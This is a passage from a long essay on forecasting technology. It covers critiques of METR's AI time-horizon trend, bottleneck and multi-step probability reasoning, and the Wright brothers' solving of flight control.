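- METR mostly chooses tasks that AI systems cannot do yet but might manage in a year or two, which could bias the results.
- AI companies can train their systems on any kind of task that a program can score, so progress on such tasks may overstate progress elsewhere.
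- Doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work people can hand over, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix.
- None of the tasks involves working back and forth with a person. It is therefore unclear whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project alone or with a manager's regular feedback.

Some of these problems affect the height of the line but not its slope. If METR's professionals took twice as long as typical engineers on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa similarly argues that even fairly large timing errors have little effect on the trend, because the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000.

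This defence fails if the error changes with task length. Kwa reports a colleague's warning that METR has no human timings for most of its longer tasks. If the experts systematically misjudged how long those tasks take, METR could be wrong about how much progress sped up in 2025. The defence also doesn't help someone who wants a date for a particular job. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but a field with a horizon 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is about 20 months if the horizon doubles every 89 days and nearly four years if it doubles every 207.

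### Too few long tasks

METR needs enough tasks that an AI system cannot do to locate the point where the system fails half the time. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states that most of the tasks behind the original chart took people eight hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the newer set, so METR had little evidence of where the model's ability ended. METR's estimate of 12 hours for the model had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote, as quoted by Lee.

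That interval covers 3.7 doublings, more than it would take to get from 16 hours to a working month. Claude Opus 4.6 was above the earlier trend line. Lee points out that this could have been a statistical accident, though many people took it as a sign of acceleration.

Timing people on longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a forum post, considers 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two specialists do each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. If the horizon doubles every few months, the tasks could be too easy to measure the limits of AI systems within a year.

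### Equal multiples and equal steps

On METR's chart, the tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. Using METR's results for 26 AI systems, they estimated each task's difficulty based on which systems had solved it. They compared this difficulty with the time the task takes a person.

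Task difficulty generally rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the time humans took, but it hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A system that can do 3-minute tasks therefore needs only a small improvement to do 30-minute ones, but a much larger one to get from 30 minutes to 5 hours. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this flat stretch, their models predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight-line model did, on all 12 of their measures.

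This finding mainly affects systems from the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the old and new curves are nearly the same. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the growth that METR observed. When they plotted a rescaled estimate of each system's ability instead of its time horizon, the points were almost identical to METR's. So METR's chart may be a good record of AI ability even where the hours on its axis are misleading.

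The result is a bigger problem for forecasts, because the longest tasks take about 30 hours and nobody knows how quickly difficulty rises between that length and a working month. If it rises slowly, a modest improvement could raise horizons from days to months. If it rises steeply, horizons could appear to stall while AI systems keep improving at the same rate.

Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*. He argues that a test can show that one AI system is better than another but not how much better, since a small step in score may be a huge step in ability, or the reverse. On this view, a benchmark can't show whether progress is accelerating. Nguyen and Fithian's results support a milder conclusion, because they estimated where the steps are unequal and corrected for it.

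### An S-curve that came too early

Other critics accept METR's measurements but doubt the exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their formula was

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is the time horizon, d is the release date and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The curve therefore levels off at γ. Its turning point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, came out at 6 June 2025. Since METR had argued that any turning point was far in the future, Ge and colleagues took this as evidence that AI progress might soon level off.

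At the turning point, σ equals one half, so the ceiling is twice the curve's height on that date. Systems released before and after the date give a rough idea of the height. According to the forum post *tdko's shortform*, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 90 minutes. GPT-5, released in August, had a horizon of 137 minutes. If the curve was between those values in June, its ceiling was between 3 hours and about 4 hours 35 minutes.

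AI systems soon passed this ceiling. METR had already published Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, on the original tasks, seven weeks before the date on Ge and colleagues' paper. That result alone proved little, because its confidence interval reached down to 1 hour 49 minutes. But Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 12 hours and Claude Mythos Preview at least 16. The newer set of tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by about a third, but raising the ceiling by the same proportion gives only about 6 hours.

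Measured by mean squared error, the S-curve fitted much better than METR's exponential (27 against 340). However, Ge and colleagues had chosen their curve to minimise this error, while METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Under the first method, a miss of ten minutes counts equally for every system, although it is trivial for GPT-5 and enormous for GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds. The S-curve therefore depended mostly on the newest systems, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair. METR's objection to S-curves is that small differences in the early data can lead to wildly different ceilings.

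Ge and colleagues also proposed a separate model, which multiplies the ability of the underlying language model by a factor for "reasoning", the step-by-step working that OpenAI introduced with its o1 systems in 2024. Each factor follows its own S-curve. The turning point was 21 November 2024 for the underlying models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, exactly a year after the simple curve's turning point. Because the second factor speeds up as the first slows down, their product can keep growing almost exponentially until the second also levels off. Continued growth would then require another advance as large as reasoning.

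The failure of the simple curve doesn't refute this model, because its forecasts stay close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and level off only afterwards. Even so, they appear to have been too low. A seven-month doubling from GPT-5's 137 minutes gives less than 7 hours by July 2026, well below the reading for Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of a working week also counts against a plateau, but it is weak evidence because it is a single second-hand figure from a new set of tasks. Ge and colleagues did not claim to offer a rigorous forecast, and they considered continued exponential growth plausible. Their broader point that the data could not exclude a slowdown was reasonable, even though the simple curve they used to make it soon failed.

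### Test hours and working hours

AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which offer a check on METR's time horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours.

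These figures allow a rough estimate of a time horizon for real research. If each task takes about the geometric midpoint of its range, and success follows the same kind of curve as METR's, the 50 percent horizon grew from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. That is slower than the 3.6 months reported for METR's new chart but faster than the seven months in the original chart. The October horizon is still far below a working week.

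The 80 percent horizon looks much worse. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam puts it at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's work, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes for Google's. He calculates that estimates based on METR's chart are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than one would predict by extending METR's line.

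Part of the gap comes from how people count the hours. METR times professionals who are new to a task, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Dividing METR's figures by ten would still leave them three or four times too long. The kind of work matters as much as its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

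METR's November update found a similar weakness in tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, AI systems had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six AI systems on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group that runs a widely used index of AI capability. None of the six, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

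## Bottlenecks, and why forecasters leave them out

A chart usually tracks one component of a technology, but the arrival date may depend on another. Gwern quotes an observer who expected smartphones to take off in 2004: "We can draw lines on a graph but we don't know the constraints." One kind of constraint is a bottleneck, an unsolved or slow component that delays the whole technology however fast the others improve.

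Suppose a household robot sees and walks well but drops wet glasses. Better vision and faster walking won't get the glasses into the dishwasher, so the hand is the bottleneck. If the hand worked but cost $50,000, the obstacle would be a cost. Hotels might buy the robot immediately, and families could follow as the price fell. If a safety regulator needed 18 months to test the robot, the obstacle would be a delay, which has a known length and requires no new discovery. If customers wanted a robot that never needed energy, the obstacle would be an impossibility, which no amount of money or time can overcome.

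A forecaster can plot a cost on a trend line, add a delay to the predicted date, and answer "never" if the technology is impossible. But there may be no way to estimate when a bottleneck will be solved, because nobody knows what the solution looks like. These categories can overlap. For example, cost is a bottleneck when a technology has to be cheap to count as having arrived.

The historian Thomas Hughes used a related term, the "reverse salient", in *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electricity supply. On a military map, a reverse salient is a stretch of an advancing front that has fallen behind the rest. In Edison's early lighting system, the part that lagged was transmission. Low-voltage direct current was economical only within about a mile of the power station, because longer lines needed too much copper. Other engineers got round this by using alternating current, because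 transformers can raise its voltage for transmission and lower it for use. But alternating current had no practical motor at first, so the motor became the next reverse salient.

Solving one bottleneck often exposes another, so a forecaster who counts only the present bottleneck will tend to predict too early a date, even if she correctly estimates how long it will take to solve.

### The latest of several dates

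A technology that needs several components is ready only when the last of them is. Suppose three engineers each correctly estimate that their own component has a 50 percent chance of being ready by 2035. If the components are independent, the chance that all three are ready by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. A manager who announces 2035 for the whole product therefore has an 87.5 percent chance of missing that date.

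The median date for the whole is when each of the three components has a 79 percent chance of being ready, because 0.79 × 0.79 × 0.79 is about one half. How much later that is than the components' own median date depends on how quickly their chances rise. In the table, each unfinished component is assumed to have about a 6.7 percent chance of being finished each year, starting in 2025, which makes its median date 2035.

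| Components needed | Chance that all are ready by 2035 | Chance each needs for an even chance overall | Years from 2025 until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 10 |
| 2 | 25% | 71% | 18 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 79% | 23 |
| 5 | 3% | 87% | 29 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 93% | 39 |

With three components, the wait more than doubles, even though nobody was too optimistic about any of them. In 2025, nobody could have predicted which would finish last.

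Correlation raises the chance that all the components will be ready, as it does with the steps of a story. Suppose the three components share a source of funding, which has an even chance of continuing. Each component has an 80 percent chance of being ready if the funding continues and a 20 percent chance if it stops. Each still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance of all three being ready is 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 26 percent, about twice the figure for independent components.

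Progress on one component can also slow another, for example when both need the same few engineers. The chance of having all three can then fall below 12.5 percent.

Alternative routes matter at least as much as correlation. If engineers can build each component in any of three independent ways, and each way has a 50 percent chance of working by 2035, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. The chance of having all three components is then 0.875³, or 67 percent. A forecaster who considers only one way to build each component will estimate 12.5 percent. But if all three ways of building a component depend on the same unsolved problem, they will tend to fail together, and having three helps much less.

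### Amdahl's law

These calculations treat a component as either ready or not. Many bottlenecks are just slow, and the computer designer Gene Amdahl described their effect in 1967, when engineers hoped to speed up computers by using many processors at once. Part of a program can be split between processors, and the rest has to run in sequence. If p is the share of the original running time that can be sped up, and s is how many times faster it becomes, the whole program runs faster by a factor of

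1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The law applies to any fixed job done in stages. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 80 of them for analysis and 20 for growing cells in a dish. If software makes the analysis ten times faster, the analysis takes 8 days and the whole project takes 28, which is 3.6 times faster. If the software makes the analysis a hundred times faster, the project is only 4.8 times faster. Even if the analysis took no time at all, growing the cells would still take 20 days, so the project could never be more than five times faster.

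A chart of analysis speed could therefore rise a thousandfold while the project's speed hardly changed after the first tenfold gain. The cells also become a larger bottleneck, going from a fifth of the project's time at the start to 71 percent once analysis is ten times faster. At that point, doubling the speed of analysis would save only four days, while halving the time for the cells would save ten.

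The limit set by Amdahl's law holds only if people go on doing the same work in the same proportions. Once analysis becomes fast, the researchers might use it to choose better experiments and grow fewer dishes of cells, which would raise the limit. Forecasters can be too pessimistic if they assume that nobody will reorganise the work around the slow part.

### What people don't notice is missing

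This arithmetic isn't hard, but a forecaster can apply it only to bottlenecks she has thought of. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when a list of possible problems leaves out important ones. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts everything that could go wrong into branches. The study used one for a car that fails to start.

One group of students saw a tree with six specific branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism) and a seventh for all other problems. They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. Two more groups saw trees with three of the six specific branches removed. The researchers warned everyone that the categories shown probably didn't cover all possibilities. If people had noticed what was missing, they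 would have moved the failures from the missing branches to "all other problems".

They moved only a small part. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives their averages and those of professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience.

| Group and missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the shortened tree | "Other" if they had allowed for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
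| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students transferred 16 percent of the missing failures in one case and 28 percent in the other, and added most of the rest to the branches they could still see. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Someone who reads a plan that mentions three obstacles may likewise misjudge why the project could stall and underestimate the chance that it will.

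Slovic and colleagues considered the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students. Their own figures suggest that expertise helped a fair amount, because the mechanics transferred 41 percent of the missing failures, compared with the students' 16 percent for the same branches. But the two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, and they still overlooked more than half of the missing failures. They also repaired this kind of machine every day, experience that an engineer working on a machine nobody has built yet doesn't have.

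People may have underestimated the "other" branch because they reasonably assumed that whoever drew the diagram had included the main problems. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this explanation against two others. People might fail to think of the missing causes, or they might think of them but file them under a remaining branch, for instance by counting an ignition fault as a battery problem. Participants had clear expectations of what a credible fault tree looks like, but these expectations explained none of the underestimate. The main reason was that the missing causes didn't come to mind, and unclear categories made the underestimate worse.

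The experiments show that people's answers depend on the diagram, but the researchers compared the groups only with each other, not with repair records, so we can't tell which answers are right. The full tree could also mislead people, since Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they split it into two. Anyone who lists obstacles can therefore influence a forecast by choosing how finely to divide them.

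### Listing the steps

If people overlook steps that nobody mentions, making them list the steps should help. In a 2004 experiment, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans asked people how many days they would need to finish their Christmas shopping. Some answered directly, and others first listed the people they planned to buy gifts for. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas report in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* that the people who made a list gave longer estimates. Psychologists call listing the parts of a task "unpacking" it. Kruger and Evans got similar results when people unpacked the formatting of a document into jobs such as adding italics and special characters.

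*Inc* magazine described guesses made after unpacking as "much more accurate", in an excerpt reproduced in NYU Stern's *Prof. Justin Kruger's research on punctuality is cited* (2015). That overstates the benefit, because people in Kruger and Evans's experiments had underestimated to begin with, so anything that lengthened their estimates would have brought them closer to the truth on average.

In *Bigger Not Better*, Peetz, Buehler and colleagues separated the two effects by studying predictions of spending. People underestimate what they will spend in an ordinary week but are roughly right about a particular occasion. Students predicted how much they would spend, either directly or after listing what they expected to buy, and later reported what they had spent.

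| What they predicted | No list: predicted | No list: actual | List: predicted | List: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A week (first study) | $83 | $131 | $170 | $173 |
| A weekend | $60 | $73 | $117 | $79 |
| A vacation | $416 | $489 | $624 | $517 |
| A week (last study) | $112 | $150 | $179 | $180 |
| A single event (last study) | $48 | $51 | $105 | $80 |

Listing the purchases nearly removed the error in predictions for a week, but it introduced an error in those for the weekend, the vacation and the single event, because it raised predictions whether or not they had been too low. In the first study, the students expected to make 3.8 purchases on average and made 3.6, but their lists missed half of the purchases they made. The total was about right because unexpected purchases replaced expected ones that never happened.

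A project plan might be useful in the same limited way. Engineers who list twelve tasks may get a more realistic total even if half the tasks turn out to be wrong. But a better total doesn't mean they have found the bottleneck.

Mentioning part of a job can make the whole job seem shorter. Hadjichristidis and colleagues asked 152 students in Trento how long they would need to format a dictionary entry. The students gave shorter estimates when the question mentioned a quick part of the job, adding italics and boldface, than when it mentioned no parts. Their estimates were longest when it mentioned a slow part, inserting phonetic characters, but not reliably longer than when it mentioned no parts.

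In another experiment, students imagined preparing for a date after a run. They expected to need longer if the question mentioned taking off their running shoes, the first step, than if it mentioned putting on the clothes they had chosen, the last. Hadjichristidis and colleagues think people imagine activities in more detail when those activities come after the point they are thinking about. If that carries over to technology, a company could make a robot seem close to ready by describing its last and easiest steps, such as the packaging and the app, and saying little about the hand. Nobody has tested this with technologies, and developing them can involve unsolved problems, which getting ready for a date does not.

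### Why the unknown looks easy

Even a careful list can include only the steps its author knows about, and people tend to think they know more than they do. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked 16 graduate students at Yale to rate, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the workings of everyday things such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. The students then explained four of them in writing, step by step, and rated themselves again. They gave another rating after answering a question that required real understanding, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to forward flight. Their ratings fell as they discovered what they couldn't explain.

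Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. In further studies with other people, they found little or no such drop for film plots or procedures such as baking cookies. The drop was much larger for devices, especially those with many visible parts compared with hidden ones. Seeing the parts seems to make people think they know how the parts work together. Someone who watches a robot walk across a stage may feel they understand robots for much the same reason. However, the researchers asked about existing machines and did not ask anyone to predict a date.

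In *the blind spot that Silicon Valley hype-artists love to exploit*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar and the editor Stuart Whatley describe a similar mistake, which they call the "horizon bias". They define it as the tendency to believe that anything experts can envisage doing with technology is imminently within reach. They argue that ignorance makes goals look more feasible, because someone who knows little biology, for example, can't see the obstacles to a cure for ageing.

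Most of the difficulties in a long project come in its later stages, which people pass over because they can only speculate about them. Agar and Whatley give the example of saying that "all we would need to do" about climate change is fund research into carbon capture until it is cheap and works at scale. The word "until" stands in for all the scientific advances that this plan still needs.

Horizon bias differs from the neglect found in the fault-tree experiments, where students knew about car batteries but forgot to count them. With horizon bias, nobody has identified the missing step. Asking people to list the steps would therefore help the students more than it would help someone planning to cure ageing.

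Agar, Whatley and Weijers (2024), in *How to Think about Progress*, suggest that memory adds to the problem, because people remember the Moon landing and the end of smallpox but forget the promises that failed. Their main example is cancer, which researchers in the early 1970s expected to defeat within five years using new chemotherapies. Agar and colleagues say these drugs have hardly affected overall cancer mortality in the 50 years since. Chemotherapy did turn several cancers, including most childhood leukaemia, from nearly always fatal to usually curable, but the researchers had wrongly treated cancer as a single problem with a single missing step.

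Horizon bias is still more of a description than a tested theory. Agar and colleagues support it with examples of disappointed hopes that they chose themselves, so their evidence has the same weakness as a list of famous blunders. People who can't see the difficulties may think a goal is near, but ignorance can also make them too pessimistic. If they can't see the solutions, they may think the goal is impossible, as the New York Times did with flying machines.

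Bottlenecks can also disappear without anyone noticing. According to Gwern, people foresaw virtual reality in the 1950s, more than half a century before computers and screens were good enough. The technology disappointed people so often that many gave up on it. Palmer Luckey, who founded the headset company Oculus, claims someone could have built his headset for a few thousand dollars in 2007 and for about $500 in 2008, but nobody was paying attention. He has an interest in portraying his rivals as slow, but if he is right, anyone who still called the hardware a bottleneck in 2010 was out of date.

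### Steps that turn out not to be necessary

Forecasters can also find bottlenecks where there are none. The essay *Technology Forecasting*, also on Gwern's website, argues that critics often identify a difficult step, assume that the technology needs it, and conclude that the technology will fail, when there is usually another way. Proof that the first aviators' machines would never flap like birds would not have ruled out human flight, because balloons, propellers, jets and rockets also work. The Manhattan Project had several methods of making material for a bomb, each of which might have failed, but it had the money to try them at the same time and needed only one to work.

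The essay recommends identifying true bottlenecks by asking how many different ways there are to do each step. It compares two proposals for producing human genomes with chosen traits. One would select among embryos over many generations in the laboratory, which requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back. There is probably only one effective way to do that, so if it fails, the whole scheme fails. The other would assemble a genome from its chemical parts, and there are many competing methods for doing so. The essay favors assembly, even though embryo selection had a considerable head start.

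Having alternatives doesn't guarantee success. Ari Allyn-Feuer, a director of AI products at the drug company GSK, wrote in 2013 that Hyperloop would not work as proposed. The proposal called for air bearings, vacuum tubes and routes along existing rights of way, and by his account every Hyperloop company later abandoned all three. They did what *Technology Forecasting* would have advised, but he says Hyperloop development had largely stopped by 2023 anyway.

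A forecaster who assumes that every step is necessary can produce a very low probability just by listing enough steps. In August 2015 the American election forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50 percent chance of surviving each, which multiplies to about 2 percent. Trump won the nomination, and Silver later criticised his own method. One unlikely event doesn't refute a 2 percent forecast, but the method had a fault that was visible beforehand. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown he is stronger than people thought, so his chance at the fourth should be higher than it was at the first.

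The funding example shows how large this effect can be. Each component alone had a 50 percent chance of being ready. If the first is ready, the funding has probably continued, so the chance for the second rises to 68 percent. If both are ready, the chance for the third rises to 76 percent. Multiplying these three chances gives the correct figure of 26 percent, while using 50 percent at every step gives only 12.5 percent.

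Yudkowsky, who had warned in *Burdensome Details* that long stories seem too probable, calls this opposite error the multiple-stage fallacy. In his view, people who multiply the probabilities of stages don't adjust each one enough to reflect that the earlier stages have succeeded. They also ignore other routes to the same result and are reluctant to call anything nearly certain. A forecaster who never gives a step more than 95 percent can't give a ten-step plan more than about a 60 percent chance, even if every step is certain to succeed.

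### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) applies such a calculation to AI. Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI and had won prizes in forecasting competitions. He and Allyn-Feuer wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at roughly 10 to 45 percent. The paper defines "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use at scale. It gives each of ten events a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

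| Event by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier events | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
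| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| A depression does not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The five technical steps bring the chance down to about 1 percent, before accounting for regulation, war or pandemics. The lowest figure, 16 percent, comes from comparing computers with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the hardware of 2023 was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and that it would improve by no more than about 100 times within 15 years. AGI would therefore have to need about a thousandth or less of the computation that they think the brain performs. They consider it 80 percent likely that the requirement is within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's, in either direction. If this uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on their estimate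 for the brain, the chance that AGI needs a thousandth or less is about 17 percent, close to their figure.

They admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". But they say they chose steps general enough to cover many different routes. The algorithms, for example, can be of any kind. They acknowledge one specific technical commitment, that AGI will almost certainly run on ordinary semiconductor chips, and they defend it at length.

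They also say that their probabilities really are conditional. They expect people in a world on the way to AGI to build chip factories and power plants far faster than today, and they raised those probabilities accordingly. But correlation can also make AGI less likely to arrive. They expect progress toward AGI to make war and strict regulation more likely, because governments and workers would see AGI as a threat.

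This answers the charge that they ignored correlation and alternatives, and most forecasters who use such chains could not answer it as well. They also treat the risk of a severe depression more carefully than the table suggests. They put its chance at about 10 percent over 20 years but think it would delay AGI beyond 2043 only half the time, which gives the 95 percent. Some of the steps are necessary only because their definition of AGI is so demanding. AI that did all office work but no plumbing could change the economy enormously without good robots, and they expect stunning advances in AI that fall short of their definition.

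It is still unclear whether ten careful guesses can support a figure as low as 0.4 percent. Correcting one of them would not change the conclusion much. If AGI needed 100,000 times less computation than assumed, the bell curve would put the cost step at about 74 percent instead of 16, but the total would still be below 2 percent. A moderate bias in every step would matter far more. If each event were half as likely to fail as estimated, so that 60 percent became 80 and 90 became 95, the total would rise from 0.4 to 12 percent, which is within the judges' range.

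## Control and the invention of the aeroplane

In September 1901 Wilbur Wright, who built bicycles in Dayton with his brother Orville, lectured to a society of engineers in Chicago. In the printed version, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), he divides the difficulties of flying into three classes, which are building wings that hold the machine up, building an engine and propellers that drive it, and balancing and steering it in the air. He believed that engineers had largely dealt with wings and power. He wrote that once balance and steering were worked out, the age of flying machines would have arrived, "for all other difficulties are of minor importance".

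The brothers flew 27 months later. If Wilbur was right that control was the bottleneck, progress in engines was the wrong basis for predicting when the aeroplane would arrive. He knew the problem better than almost anyone alive, but he had just spent two summers working on balance, which may have made it seem more important to him than the other problems.

Octave Chanute, the society's president and a builder of gliders, introduced the lecture by recalling that engineers who looked into flying soon decided the great obstacle was the lack of a light enough motor. In the 15 years before 1901, the weight of the lightest steam engines had fallen from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10. Chanute saw "some hope" of flight, but he warned that a motor would be no use until somebody had made the machine safe and stable.

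Gliders are hard to keep stable because the centre of pressure, the point where the air's push on the wing effectively acts, keeps moving. Wright explains that a glider balances only while this point coincides with the centre of gravity, and every gust moves it by changing the angle at which the wing meets the air. On a flat wing, the centre of pressure moves forward as the angle gets smaller, so if the nose drops, the push raises it again. Curved wings give much better lift, but at small angles their centre of pressure moves quickly backward instead, so a nose that starts to drop will drop further.

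### Maxim, Lilienthal and Langley

Hiram Maxim, who had made his fortune from the machine gun, worked on power first. In 1894, in Kent, England, he ran a steam-driven machine weighing 8,000 pounds along a railway track, with guard rails to keep it from rising far. It lifted so hard that it broke a guard rail, and Maxim shut off the steam. Wright told the engineers that a machine, apparently Maxim's, though Wright didn't name him, had failed because nobody could balance and steer it. Wright was inferring this, since Maxim never let the machine fly freely.

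The German engineer Otto Lilienthal started with the problem of balance and flew without an engine. He made about 2,000 glides from hilltops, shifting his body to follow the centre of pressure, until he died in a fall in 1896. Wright calculated that Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air over five years, or nine seconds a glide. He said nobody would think it safe for a cyclist with so little practice to ride through a crowded city street. He thought this lack of practice was the main reason the problem had gone unsolved for so long.

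Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, flew unpiloted steam-powered models more than half a mile in 1896. The US War Department then gave him $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a man. His assistant Charles Manly developed a petrol engine for it that produced about 52 horsepower and was exceptionally light for its power. The wings sloped upward in a shallow V, which was supposed to level the machine automatically. The pilot had a rudder and a movable tail but no way to raise one wing and lower the other. Langley's team never tested the full-size design as a glider, and Manly, who was to be the pilot, had never flown anything. On 7 October and 8 December 1903, a catapult on a houseboat launched the machine over the Potomac, and both times it fell into the river.

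The Wrights flew nine days after the second failure, with an engine of about 12 horsepower.

| Machine | Weight with crew | Engine power | Weight per horsepower | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxim, 1894 | 8,000 lb | about 360 hp | 22 lb | lifted, but only on its track |
| Langley, 1903 | about 750 lb | about 52 hp | 14 lb | fell into the river twice |
| Wrights, 1903 | about 750 lb | about 12 hp | about 60 lb | flew four times |

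The machine with the least power for its weight was the only one that flew. Power was therefore not enough, though the table doesn't prove that the other two failed for lack of control. Langley and Manly blamed the launching gear for both crashes, and later engineers have tended to blame a weak frame. Langley's aircraft may have broken up before poor balance could bring it down. In 1914 the aviator Glenn Curtiss got it off the water for short hops, and the Smithsonian presented this as proof that Langley's design could have flown. But Curtiss had first altered the machine in many ways, as the Smithsonian admitted in 1942.

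Langley would probably have found whatever was wrong by gliding, at low speed and low cost. Wright made this point about Lilienthal, who started with balance and so avoided the usual expense of fitting engines to machines that nobody could control.

### How the Wrights learned to balance

The brothers planned to get hours of practice by building a glider and flying it tied to a rope. A wind of about 18 miles an hour would hold it up while the pilot hovered a few feet above the sand at Kitty Hawk, on the coast of North Carolina.

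They also replaced Lilienthal's method of control, in which the pilot shifted his body. The pilot's weight limited how much control this gave, however large the wings were. In the Wrights' method, which became known as wing warping, the pilot pulled on wires to twist the wings so that one end met the air at a steeper angle than the other. The steeper end produced more lift, and the machine rolled. The pilot raised or lowered the nose by tilting a small horizontal surface in front of the wings.

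In 1900 the Wright brothers flew their glider mostly as a kite, working the controls with cords from the ground. Warping the wings was much more effective than moving the pilot. But the wings lifted far less than they should have, so the glider could carry a man only in a strong wind, and the brothers got about two minutes of practice instead of the hours they had planned.

The Wrights' 1901 glider had 308 square feet of wing, about twice the area of Lilienthal's. On the first day the pilot needed the full power of the front surface to keep it from diving or stalling. Two colleagues in the camp had suggested that the centre of pressure moved backward at small angles, but the Wrights did not believe it at first. To test this, they removed the upper wing and flew it alone as a kite. It pulled its cord upward in a light wind, when it flew at a steep angle, but downward in a strong wind, when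 the angle was small. The centre of pressure had therefore moved behind the centre of gravity at the small angle. The Wrights flattened the curve of the ribs, and the glider became manageable again, making glides of up to 389 feet.

The lift was still wrong. The accepted formula was

lift = k × V² × S × C

where V is the wind speed in miles an hour, S the wing area in square feet, and k a constant for air pressure, usually given as 0.005. C is the share of the full pressure that a wing gets at a given angle. Lilienthal's table gave 0.545 for an angle of 3 degrees. In a 17-mile wind, the 1901 glider should have lifted 0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545, or about 243 pounds, just enough for the machine and its pilot at 240. In fact it would not lift even the empty machine, which weighed 100.

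Wright listed several errors that could explain the shortfall in lift. The wind gauge read nearly 15 percent too high, the constant was at least 20 percent too large, and Lilienthal's figure was nearly 50 percent too large. Lift depends on the square of the wind speed, so correcting the gauge error multiplies the expected lift by about 0.76. Correcting the other two multiplies it by about 0.83 and 0.67, which leaves 42 percent of the expected lift, or about 102 pounds. Stacking one wing above the other reduced the lift a little further.

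So Wilbur's own lecture contradicts his claim that the wings were a minor difficulty. The lack of lift also delayed the work on control, because it kept the pilot from practising. In the autumn of 1901 the brothers built a wind tunnel, a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end. They balanced the lift of a small model wing against the air's push on flat plates. The same air struck both, so an error in the wind speed cancelled out. They compared dozens of wing shapes, and *The Wright Brothers*, an older history, records that they tabulated thousands of readings. The results led them to trust Lilienthal's table more than they had in the summer, and to trust the old constant less. They chose longer, narrower wings.

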